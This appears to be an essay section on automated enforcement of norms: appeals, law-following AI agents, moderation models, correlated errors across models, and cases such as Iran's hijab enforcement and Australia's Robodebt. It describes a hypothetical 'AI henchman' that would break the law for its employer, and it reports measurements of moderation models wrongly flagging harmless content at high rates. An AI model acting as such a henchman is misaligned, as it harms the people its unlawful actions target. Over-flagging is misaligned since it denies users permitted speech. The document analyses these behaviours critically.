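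Abiri also proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. For the platform that banned pictures of violent leaders, the register would show 1,000 successful appeals about mistaken identity, many failed appeals from teachers and museums, and no changes to the rule. Anyone could then see which complaint kept recurring. The operator would have to remove personal details, especially from appeals about benefits or medical circumstances. It would also have to classify appeals by what people were objecting to, because otherwise the teachers' objection to the rule would appear only as a series of correct removals.

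Abiri warns that appeals can become mostly for show, because organisations gain respect by displaying procedures even when those procedures change very little. His own aim of legitimacy carries a similar risk. He defines legitimacy as people's belief that those in power use it rightfully, and people can believe this even when a rule is bad. He cites Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that legal form made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents in China, without any guarantee of rights or independent courts. A well-kept register could therefore help entrench a mistaken rule by making people more willing to accept it. An assessor should look for rules that changed because of appeals, particularly rules the operator had wanted to keep.

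### The case for strict compliance

Strict automated compliance can also protect people, especially when it binds the government. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer should serve their employers loyally but refuse to break the law, whatever their instructions. It does not insist that they obey every law, and it gives most weight to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. It considers the case strongest for agents that exercise government power.

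A leader who wants to rule illegally currently needs the help of soldiers, police and civil servants. Some of them may refuse on principle, and others because they fear being prosecuted or sued. An AI agent may have neither reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent whose developer made it only to be loyal, and which would break the law for its employer whenever the benefits outweighed the risk of getting caught.

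They illustrate the danger with a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a person under the relevant statute, the medical staff did not know the note was false, and the state may be immune. An agent that refused to break the law would not have forged the note.

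The proposal is a form of enforcement by design, but it restrains the officials who would otherwise enforce rules on everyone else. It could also protect the ways people can change rules, since an agent bound by constitutional law should refuse to help a government defy a court or rig an election.

O'Keefe and colleagues also prefer the law to values a developer chooses privately. In a republic, elected representatives make the law, and courts settle disputes about what it means. Users have no comparable way to challenge a developer's values. In 2024, for example, Google's attempt to make its image generator show more diverse people led it to depict German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product.

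This argument depends on the quality of the laws and the institutions that make them. If a legislature lawfully passed an unjust criminal law, every agent designed to follow criminal law could be expected to obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be the only constraint on AI agents, and they leave room for moral reasoning. They also accept, citing Custers, that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, so an agent should perhaps be able to take some legal risks.

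One option that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss for handling uncertain law is for the agent to predict what a court would decide and act accordingly. An agent that strictly followed such predictions would refuse to help anyone break a law to bring a test case against it, even if the precedent supporting that law was old and weak. The agent would also have little basis for predictions about many legal limits on the American executive, because those limits never come before a court. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should be able to refuse them. If agents had to accept them all, a president could reinterpret the limits that the agents were supposed to uphold.

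If all such agents followed the courts, one district judge might change how they all behaved. The ruling would take effect everywhere at once, whether it corrected a bad rule or was itself mistaken. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, picked at random from around the country, should hear these disputes first.

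## Whether many deployers with different rules prevent entrenchment

Deployers enforce different norms, so defenders of automation argue that no single error reaches everybody, as a mistaken ruling would if every AI agent obeyed the same courts. If one platform removes a museum's picture of a dictator, the museum can post it on another, and if no harm follows there, the first platform has some evidence that its rule is too strict. Defenders also argue that each deployer can change the norm its software applies without building new software.

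### Different norms in different places

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, give the fullest defence of variety. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would eventually agree on a single ethics. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty and describe society as a patchwork quilt, in which each patch is a community with its own norms. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold the communities together, although the communities never come to share the same values.

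They would like AI to follow this pattern, with communities shaping the norms of the systems they use, systems that keep adjusting to feedback, and authority divided among users, app makers, platforms and regulators. A single system for everyone has to suit the strictest place where people use it. If it can't tell a library from a casino, its designers will make it fit for the library, and it will follow the library's norms in the casino too.

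Variety could also help people discover errors in their norms. Leibo and colleagues think that people have trouble telling their important rules from their "silly" ones, because breaking either kind brings the same sort of disapproval. A community that watches another manage without a rule learns something it could not learn by introspection. For example, if one Australian state let drivers nominate an adult passenger to take a seatbelt fine, the others could see whether more passengers went without seatbelts.

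The argument for having many deployers with different rules supports peace between communities better than justice within them. A community can treat its own members terribly, and the existence of kinder communities does not help those members unless they can leave or someone intervenes. Leibo and colleagues accept that plural societies often rely on widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, and that a community's norms reach outsiders, as when a social media platform enforces its content rules on billions of people. They worry most that one group, with or without AI, could gain overwhelming power over the rest. The diversity of rules would not survive that, so it can't be the only protection against it.

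### Many enforcers of one norm

A paper on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, contains another version of the argument, in which the enforcement of norms is decentralised. The paper builds on Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's theory of how norms survive without a police force.

In this theory, a *classification institution*, such as a court, a legislature or custom, labels some acts as punishable. When someone commits such an act, ordinary people who were not harmed by it punish them by criticising them, shunning them or refusing to do business with them. Once people expect this punishment, they mostly avoid the act.

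Punishing others takes effort, so the theory has to explain why people do it. They may like to see wrongdoers punished, they may face disapproval if they let an offence pass, or they may want to show that they still support the system. The theory also has to explain why they all punish the same things. They do so because an institution labels which acts are wrong. People will follow these labels only if the labels are stable, clear and general, and the institution decides on them neutrally. An institution that meets these conditions can change a norm without causing disorder. One of the paper's examples is the seatbelt law, which people came to treat as normal after legislators passed it.

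On this theory, anyone who wants to enforce a norm needs many people to cooperate. A ruler without an army has to persuade people who could refuse or leave. Even a modern state depends on police who will make arrests and judges who will convict. If enough of these people think a norm is wrong, it stops working.

AI agents could soon do much of the buying, hiring and contracting through which people now enforce norms informally. The Knight First Amendment Institute paper argues that these agents should have *normative competence*, the ability to detect a social sanction, work out which behaviour caused it and adjust. It also argues that they should punish violations. A purchasing agent, for example, should refuse to buy from a supplier that breaks the law, because suppliers would have less reason to obey it if AI customers bought from anyone. In unclear cases, the agent could consult a model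 specification institution, a new kind of body in which citizens' assemblies, experts or juries would set standards and software would answer agents' questions as they arose.

Having many deployers would add enforcers, but they would still enforce the same norms. The underlying theory requires a single shared set of labels in each area of life, since otherwise people would punish different things. Suppose that thousands of automated purchasing agents consult the same institution and it wrongly lists a supplier as a lawbreaker. The supplier could lose all of those customers in an afternoon. Some human buyers would have kept buying because they knew the supplier or never saw the list, which would have given the supplier time to get the mistake corrected. Uneven enforcement of this kind also allows people to let a bad norm lapse.

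The paper addresses some of this. It describes citizens' refusal to go along with unlawful government decrees as an important protection for democracy. It proposes that agents be able to tell a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accidental breach, and it would allow a trade association to run its own institution, which firms could join or ignore. But these are proposals for research, and the paper does not test whether agents built to punish on an institution's word would ever decline to do so.

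### One model, many policies

Deployers can apply different norms even if they all use the same model. An older kind of moderation program learns its norm from labelled examples, so a platform that wants a different norm needs new labels and more training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that instead read the norm each time they make a decision. The process has four steps:

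1. The deployer writes a policy that says what it forbids.
2. The deployer's software sends the model this policy together with a post.
3. The model reasons about whether the post breaks the policy.
4. The model returns a label, along with reasoning that the deployer can read.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". If a forum decides to allow swearing, its moderators delete a sentence from the policy, and the model applies the new version to the next post. Another forum can run an identical copy of the model and keep the ban. OpenAI has published the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behavior, so deployers can run the models on their own machines. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model fits on a single high-end chip.

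A deployer that writes its own policy still doesn't fully control the decisions made under it. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger of the models scored 46.3 per cent on OpenAI's own test of several policies, slightly better than the 43.2 per cent of GPT-5, a much larger general model. The test is hard, so the model doesn't necessarily get most ordinary posts wrong. But OpenAI acknowledges that programs trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. Deployers may therefore have to choose between a norm they can change quickly and one that their software applies more accurately.

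Changing the policy can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested whether models judging the same content under different criteria changed their verdicts when they should. Under one criterion, every model wrongly flagged content far more often than it missed violations, apparently because it overreacted to superficial cues. Under criteria that depended on the speaker's intent or on whether the content could be acted on, the models mostly erred by missing violations in one collection of comments. In a collection of chatbot conversations, GPT-5.2 and two other models flagged too much under those criteria, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed too much. A platform that replaces a rule about words with a rule about intent should therefore measure its errors again.

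Deployers who are free to write different policies may still end up with the same ones. ROOST, a non-profit founded by OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox, helped write the user guide. Maginative reports that ROOST also aims to give smaller platforms shared policy templates. A good template saves a small forum a lot of work and probably improves its rules. But if the template's author forgets to make an exception for history lessons, every forum that copies the template will lack one too.

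General assistants also come with rules that deployers cannot edit. Leibo and colleagues accept this kind of division, in which the supplier of a base model maintains fundamental safety guardrails and other companies adapt the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the companies' models should behave, divide control similarly. Deployers can change many defaults, such as the assistant's tone and the subjects it will discuss, but they can't lift some prohibitions, such as those on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, also gives users some protection from deployers. The assistant should tell users when it can't help them, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

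Few people would want deployers to be able to lift the ban on weapons. But an error in a reserved rule affects every product built on the model, and no deployer can correct it. Leibo and colleagues warn that even principles meant to be neutral carry assumptions from the moral traditions of the people who write them. The best candidates for reserved rules are therefore the same core rules that are safest to automate. Reserving more rules than these weakens the argument that deployer control prevents entrenchment.

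### When separate deployers make the same mistake

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what happens when many firms use the same hiring algorithm. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) recounts that they compared this to farmers all planting the same crop, who can lose everything to one disease. In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and several co-authors found that systems trained with shared components could also produce the same outcomes for the same people.

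Suppose that each of five deployers wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the people it should accept. If their errors are independent, all five will reject one in 100,000 of those people (0.1⁵), compared with one in 10 if they use identical software.

Real deployers probably fall somewhere in between. The table below shows figures for a million people who all deserve to be accepted. In the middle row, one person in ten is a hard case, whom each deployer wrongly rejects 55 per cent of the time. Each deployer wrongly rejects only 5 per cent of everyone else, so its overall error rate is still 10 per cent.

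| How errors fall | Wrongly rejected at least once | Wrongly rejected by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 410,000 | 10 |
| More often on hard cases | 302,000 | 5,000 |
| Always on the same people | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The deployers make 500,000 wrong decisions in every row, but when their errors are correlated, those decisions fall on fewer people. If someone needs only one acceptance, such as one job or one place to publish, the last column matters, and monoculture is much worse. If one wrong decision is enough to harm someone, as when any of five agencies can accuse them of fraud, the first column matters, and fewer people are wronged under monoculture. An assessor should know which situation applies before treating variety among deployers as a safeguard.

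In the middle row, the deployers have trouble judging the same people, but they need not have copied one another. This shared difficulty alone makes total rejection about 500 times as common as it would be if their errors were independent.

### How often different models agree on a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

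Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two deployers that each pick one of the best models could therefore end up with more similar mistakes than two that choose carelessly. Kim and colleagues caution that good models may give certain wrong answers more often because those answers are closer to the truth.

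These percentages do not apply directly to enforcement. A moderation model usually chooses between two answers, so two models that are both wrong about a post must agree. The important figure for enforcement is how often both models are wrong about the same post.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to supplying that figure. On 1.6 per cent of its questions, all 15 models gave a wrong answer. Even if each model had been wrong 40 per cent of the time, all 15 would have missed the same question only about once in a million questions if their errors were independent. On questions they got wrong, the models chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

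In the same study, the best of the 15 models answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and for about five-sixths of those it missed, at least one other model had the right answer. This is some reason to favour having many models, but it is hard to know which one is right. A majority vote among the 15 was right only 84.3 per cent of the time, less often than the best model alone. Someone who has other evidence, such as the text of the statute, could use a dissenting model to support an appeal, but counting how many models agree is much less useful.

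Switching to a different type of AI may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models scored material against written criteria. The two types tended to make the same errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers could not determine why. The models may have learned the same habits in training. The people who set the correct scores may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case part of the apparent error is a mismatch between the written norm and the one those people held.

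The best evidence on the other side comes from small moderation models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85 per cent of harmless content on average, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10 per cent. Out of every 100 harmless posts, OLMo would therefore let through at least 75 that Llama would flag. Someone whose posts kept disappearing from a platform that used Llama could fare much better on one that used OLMo. But OLMo missed 54 per cent of harmful content, and Llama missed 8 per cent. Few platforms would want either model, and the models they would accept may be more alike, given what Kim and colleagues found about accurate models.

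### People whom everyone rejects

Most research on the consequences of monoculture concerns hiring, where an applicant needs only one acceptance. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rank real résumés for simulated firms, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all 20 firms had used a single model to fill the same job, 75 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms used different models, around 20 per cent got none, still far more than the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had chosen independently.

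Bone and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which models become alike. They compared ten models, each from a different company, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two fictional job candidates. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent before post-training and 17.3 per cent after it. If each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, the rate would have been about 1 per cent.

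Much of this agreement arose because post-training made the models better at matching a candidate's skills and experience to the job, so they more often agreed on who was the weaker candidate. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1 per cent for people over 40 and 14.5 per cent for younger people. An older applicant could meet the same bias at firms that had bought their models from different companies. All ten models were small enough to run on one chip, and the invented candidates had no full résumés, so the size of the effect may differ in real hiring.

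*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real applications from 3.4 million people whom the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and one of the vendor's 555 algorithms used the results to decide whether to recommend them for a position. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with each applicant facing the vendor's average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have got none. Total rejection was also more common than the paper's baseline predicted, and that baseline allows for the possibility that some people applied for more selective positions.

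They contrast this with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Those firms did not share a single screening system, and applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as they would be if the firms decided independently. The two groups of jobs differed in several ways, so this is only a rough comparison between shared software and ordinary hiring.

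Shared data can link decisions even when the algorithms differ. The vendor stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache was judged on that result by every employer that used the vendor in that period. The same could happen to users if platforms shared records of their past violations.

When Bommasani and colleagues ran the games of 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's algorithms, every applicant passed at least 52. A person would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. The study did not test whether the games predict how well people do a job, so it doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistaken.

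Some economists think that monoculture in hiring is less harmful than these figures suggest. The number of jobs is limited, and if all the firms want the same people, each of those people can take only one job, so the firms must hire others for the rest. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, the people who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which also considers who ends up with a job, argues that critics of monoculture need an alternative that reduces exclusion rather than just moving it onto other people.

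This defence does not work for enforcement. A firm that turns down one applicant usually hires another, but a platform that wrongly bans a user doesn't open a place for someone else, and a traffic authority has no fixed number of fines to hand out. When all the enforcers make the same mistake about someone, nobody else gains an opportunity that offsets that person's loss.

### Who can leave

Most of these measurements count how many separate decisions a person could get. A person also has to be able to move from one enforcer to another, and how hard this is varies widely. Someone banned from a hobby forum can join another within minutes. A shop that sells through its social media account may lose its customers if it moves, and a political campaigner may lose her audience.

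Users who leave can get a rule corrected only if the deployer notices and cares. A deployer that loses a tenth of its users over a new rule will probably reconsider, but if a few hundred history teachers leave, it may never find out why. The users who stay will mostly be those who mind the rule less.

A warehouse worker whom software has disciplined for pausing too long can resign, but risks months without pay, and the next warehouse may use the same software. The threat of losing a job also gives an employer far more power over a worker than most platforms have over their users. Having many employers protects workers only when work is easy to find and the employers use different systems.

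Escaping a state's rules is even harder. Lisa, the Perth mother, would have to move out of Western Australia to avoid its seatbelt cameras, and New South Wales also has cameras and fines drivers for their passengers' seatbelt offences. Voting and campaigning give her some influence over the rule but no quick way to avoid it.

In all these cases, the deployer has the power to change the rule. Custom policies let a forum become more tolerant, as Meta did when it loosened its rules in 2025, but they let a government become stricter just as easily. A developer's reserved rules might stop some abuses, though a government can avoid many of those rules by building its own system or adapting a model whose weights are public. The deployer-control argument therefore shows that somebody can correct a bad norm, but not that they have any reason to.

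### Iran's headscarf rules

Iran's rulers made the hijab, or headscarf, compulsory for women in the early 1980s. Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* summarises research by the analysis group Raaznet into how the authorities now enforce the rule. People use an app called Nazer to report the location and number plate of a woman seen without a hijab. The police check the report against linked identity and vehicle records, then send a warning by text message or impose a fine. A campaign in 2025 likewise relied on number plates, ownership records and mobile phone data instead of facial recognition. Human informants still do some of the detecting, so the automation largely consists of identifying and notifying the woman.

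The state has all the control that the deployer-control argument requires. It writes the rule, could drop it at any time, and runs the system that enforces it. The women subject to the rule cannot change it or choose another enforcer, and most cannot easily leave the country.

In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. The authorities attributed her death to natural causes, but a UN-mandated investigation concluded that physical violence in custody had caused it, according to Gulf News' *Iran’s women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them*. Protests spread nationwide, and a UN committee cited credible reports that security forces killed more than 550 people, including at least 68 children. Many women then stopped wearing the headscarf. In 2024 Iran approved a law with tougher penalties and more surveillance, but its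 Supreme National Security Council intervened and the authorities never put the law into effect.

Enforcement had eased dramatically by September 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (The Korea Times, 2026). Hard-liners wanted a clampdown, but senior leaders feared a backlash while the country was at war with the United States and its economy was close to collapse. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, a politician and the supreme leader's father-in-law, said wartime conditions prevented the authorities from dealing with the matter as they should.

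Automated enforcement therefore did not lock the norm in, which counts against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument. The case offers pluralists little support, though, because the pressure on Iran's rulers came from Iranian women, not from other countries' more lenient rules. So many women openly broke the rule that the rulers became wary of punishing them all, but hundreds of people died before that happened. The war makes it impossible to know how long the rulers would have held back without it.

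They could still reverse course. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that the patrols have largely vanished from the streets but the law remains. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes a new "moral security" court in Tehran and, citing BBC Persian, a renewed presence of morality police. Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* reports that in June 2026 a court in Qom sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight members of her band and crew to 74 lashes, after she performed with her hair uncovered in a concert she streamed online.

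The state has also put pressure on businesses. Karimi and Lister report that on 19 July the authorities closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran for failing to enforce the hijab. The threat of closure makes café owners enforce the rule, whatever they think of it. This resembles the decentralized punishment in Hadfield and Weingast's theory, but without the democratic control that the Knight paper requires. A woman can choose freely among Tehran's many cafés, but they must all apply the same rule by law, so her real choice depends on how many owners will risk closure to serve her. That September, the Associated Press described videos of women sitting without headscarves at outdoor cafés in the city.

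## Whether the effects can be reversed

Iran's authorities eased enforcement of the headscarf law but left the law unchanged. An operator who wants to reverse an automated system's effects may need separate steps to switch the system off, change the rule it applies, correct its past decisions, and undo its effect on what people believe and dare to do.

| What has to be reversed | Who can order it | Main costs |
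|---|---|---|
| The system's operation | The operator or a court | Breaches go undetected, and income from penalties stops |
| The rule | The legislature for a law, the deployer for its own rule, the developer for a rule built into the model | People whom the old rule protected lose that protection |
| Past decisions | The operator, a tribunal or a court | Refunds, compensation, and the work of finding and checking each case |
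| Effects on belief and behaviour | Nobody | Years of trying to regain trust, perhaps without success |

Correcting a rule does not necessarily reverse the penalties already imposed under it. Canberra, for example, fixed the law behind its seatbelt cameras but kept the fines that drivers had already paid. A court can reverse more. The ruling on the American humanities grants restored all of them at once, but 13 months after the government had cancelled them.

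The effects on belief and behaviour are the hardest to measure. In the Facebook study, people commented less after a deletion, but only briefly, which suggests that one deletion rarely silences anyone for long. An accusation of fraud may have a more lasting effect.

### Correcting software and correcting people

The best-known case that software is easier to correct is Mullainathan's *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), which compares two studies he co-wrote. In the first, researchers answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which carried a distinctively black name. Résumés with white names got 50 per cent more callbacks. The study took months of faxing résumés and waiting by the phone, and it did not establish which firms were at fault. There was also no obvious remedy, since training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest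 effect at best.

The second study examined a program that had affected roughly 100 million people by helping American health systems decide which patients should get extra care. The program used patients' health care costs to measure how sick they were. Because society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, it underestimated black patients' needs. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of black patients who got extra help. The researchers found the problem by checking what the program would do with hundreds of thousands of patients. They then built a prototype of a fairer version, as did the manufacturer, and many health systems accepted the researchers' offer of free help.

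The same advantages could apply to enforcement. One edit to the software changes every later decision. If the operator has kept the data behind its old decisions, it can also rerun them with the corrected software and list the ones that change. A police force that discovers its officers have been too hard on teenagers cannot recheck ten years of roadside conversations in this way.

Mullainathan attached a condition, which he called "proper regulation" and thought the United States lacked. Companies would have to store the data they used to build and test their software, and a well-funded agency would need trained auditors to examine it. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attached a similar condition to their claim that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect.

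The article met resistance. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) describes a split between "bias-fixers", who agreed with Mullainathan, and "bias-blockers", who wanted to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions. Fortune (2019) objected that algorithms are harder to fix in practice. It quoted Manish Raghavan, who had examined 19 hiring-software vendors and pointed out that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones.

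As Raghavan's remark suggests, the health program was unusually easy to fix because the researchers could compare equally sick patients and so knew what a fair result would look like. With a seatbelt law or a rule about hate speech, people often disagree about the right result, and testing the software can't settle that disagreement. It also helped that the manufacturer had never intended the bias and, unlike some operators, was willing to remove it.

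### Meta's changes of January 2025

A willing operator can change its rules and enforcement quickly. On 7 January 2025, without needing outside approval, Meta loosened its rules on hate speech, cut back its automated scanning and announced changes to fact-checking. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, presented this as a return to the company's roots in free expression. According to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the hate speech changes took effect immediately worldwide, while other major changes at first affected only American users.

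Opinions differed on whether the change would do more good than harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, calculated that Meta could stop enforcing its policies in 97 per cent of key areas, including bullying and incitement to violence. This figure was a forecast based on the new policies, not a count of harmful posts. The digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and cited reports from that week that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would loosen its restrictions uniformly, not just for the political topics that mattered most in the United States.

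Meta reported later in 2025 that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It also reported that bullying and violent content had become slightly more common on Facebook. The fall in mistakes does not establish that Meta's decisions became more accurate, because a platform that removes fewer posts will also wrongly remove fewer. If 10 per cent of removals are wrong throughout, cutting removals from 1 million posts to 500,000 reduces mistakes from 100,000 to 50,000.

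Loosening a rule also doesn't by itself help people whose posts the software has already removed. And an executive who can relax a rule overnight can tighten it just as quickly. Users who dislike Meta's present rules may be glad that the company can change them so easily, but users who rely on those rules are no better protected from the next change than they were from the last. An operator could reduce this risk by committing to a notice period, except in emergencies, so that people could object before a change took effect, though it would then also be slower to correct bad rules.

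### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had the same basic flaw as Michigan's fraud detector but operated on a far larger scale, and the government took more than four years to stop it. Australian social security benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, which recipients report to an agency called Centrelink. From July 2015, software compared these reports with tax office records. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software spread a person's income for the year evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any fortnight in which the person had reported less than this average as a possible overpayment.

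A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lose her job, and truthfully report no income for the second half. Her income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, suppose her benefit was A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$50, so the software would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights out of work. It would demand A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

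The method was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as an expert witness to the later royal commission wrote in The Conversation.

Before raising a debt, the system sent the person a letter asking them to explain the difference. If they did not reply or could not produce enough evidence, the system treated the average as correct. The scheme reviewed years as far back as 2010–11, and people often had trouble finding payslips and bank statements that old. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634*, the federal court judgment on the first class action, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

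### The warnings

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal difficulty, and the committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal.

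By the end of 2016 the scheme faced widespread public criticism, and in January 2017 the department paused it to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry. The Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability and transparency, and said that better planning and testing could have reduced many of the problems. But the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department restarted it. The anti-corruption commission later found that another senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry.

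Meanwhile, people who challenged their debts were winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. By 30 May 2017 it had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government neither changed its method nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. Murphy thought either course could have spared a great many people hardship and distress.

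The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke the law. On 27 November the government conceded a test case brought by a woman named Amato.

### Refunds and compensation

In February 2020 the government stopped defending averaging in court but still denied that it owed restitution to the people in the class action, arguing that some of them really had been overpaid. The minister announced refunds that May.

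| Step | Date | Time since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | January 2017 | 1½ years |
| End of debts based only on averaging | November 2019 | More than 4 years |
| First refunds | July 2020 | 5 years |
| Court approves A$112 million in compensation | June 2021 | 6 years |
| Court approves a further A$475 million | June 2026 | 11 years |

The refunds went quickly once they began. By the time the two sides settled the class action, in November 2020, the government had repaid A$707.9 million, or 94 per cent of what it had taken. This supports Mullainathan, since the department could identify the people affected from its own records. But those records didn't include everyone's fortnightly earnings, so the department couldn't have rerun the cases correctly from them alone. Instead, it cancelled every debt based on averaging. Some people may therefore have kept money they weren't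 entitled to, but that seems better than asking hundreds of thousands of people to hunt for old payslips again.

The first settlement averaged less than A$300 for each of the roughly 394,000 people entitled to a share. Murphy approved it partly because he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to explain it as "a stuff-up (even a massive one)" rather than a conspiracy. A royal commission that began in 2022, after a change of government, uncovered evidence he had not seen. Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

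The new evidence reopened the question of compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge approved a second settlement in June 2026. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and legal and other costs bring the total to A$548.5 million. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the class action's funder took a dispute over the payout to an appeals court in August. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the money was still expected to reach people before the end of 2026, and that the government was preparing a law to exempt it from tax and income tests.

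SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about A$1 billion in cancelled unpaid debts. The refunds and the two settlements add up to roughly A$1.4 billion.

Neither figure includes the harm that money could not repair. People who wrote to the court described shame at being branded "welfare cheats", and one mother said that her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt he did not owe. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, argued that the scheme had made people less willing to trust or deal with government services. If someone who needs a benefit is now afraid to claim it, a refund of an old debt may not change their mind, and the agency will have no record of the missing claim.

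### What made correction slow

Anyone who had worked irregular hours could see what was wrong with Robodebt. Officials ended the practice by deciding to stop, and nobody needed to retrain the software or discover a subtle bias in it. Mullainathan compares changing software with changing people, but in this case the people in charge had to change before the software could.

The delay did so much harm because the system worked so fast. Over its lifetime it raised unlawful debts against an average of about 8,000 people a month. An office of biased officials that wronged 50 people a month and took ten years to reform would have wronged 6,000, fewer than the system did in an average month. Software can therefore do more harm than biased officials before anyone corrects it, even if it is easier to correct.

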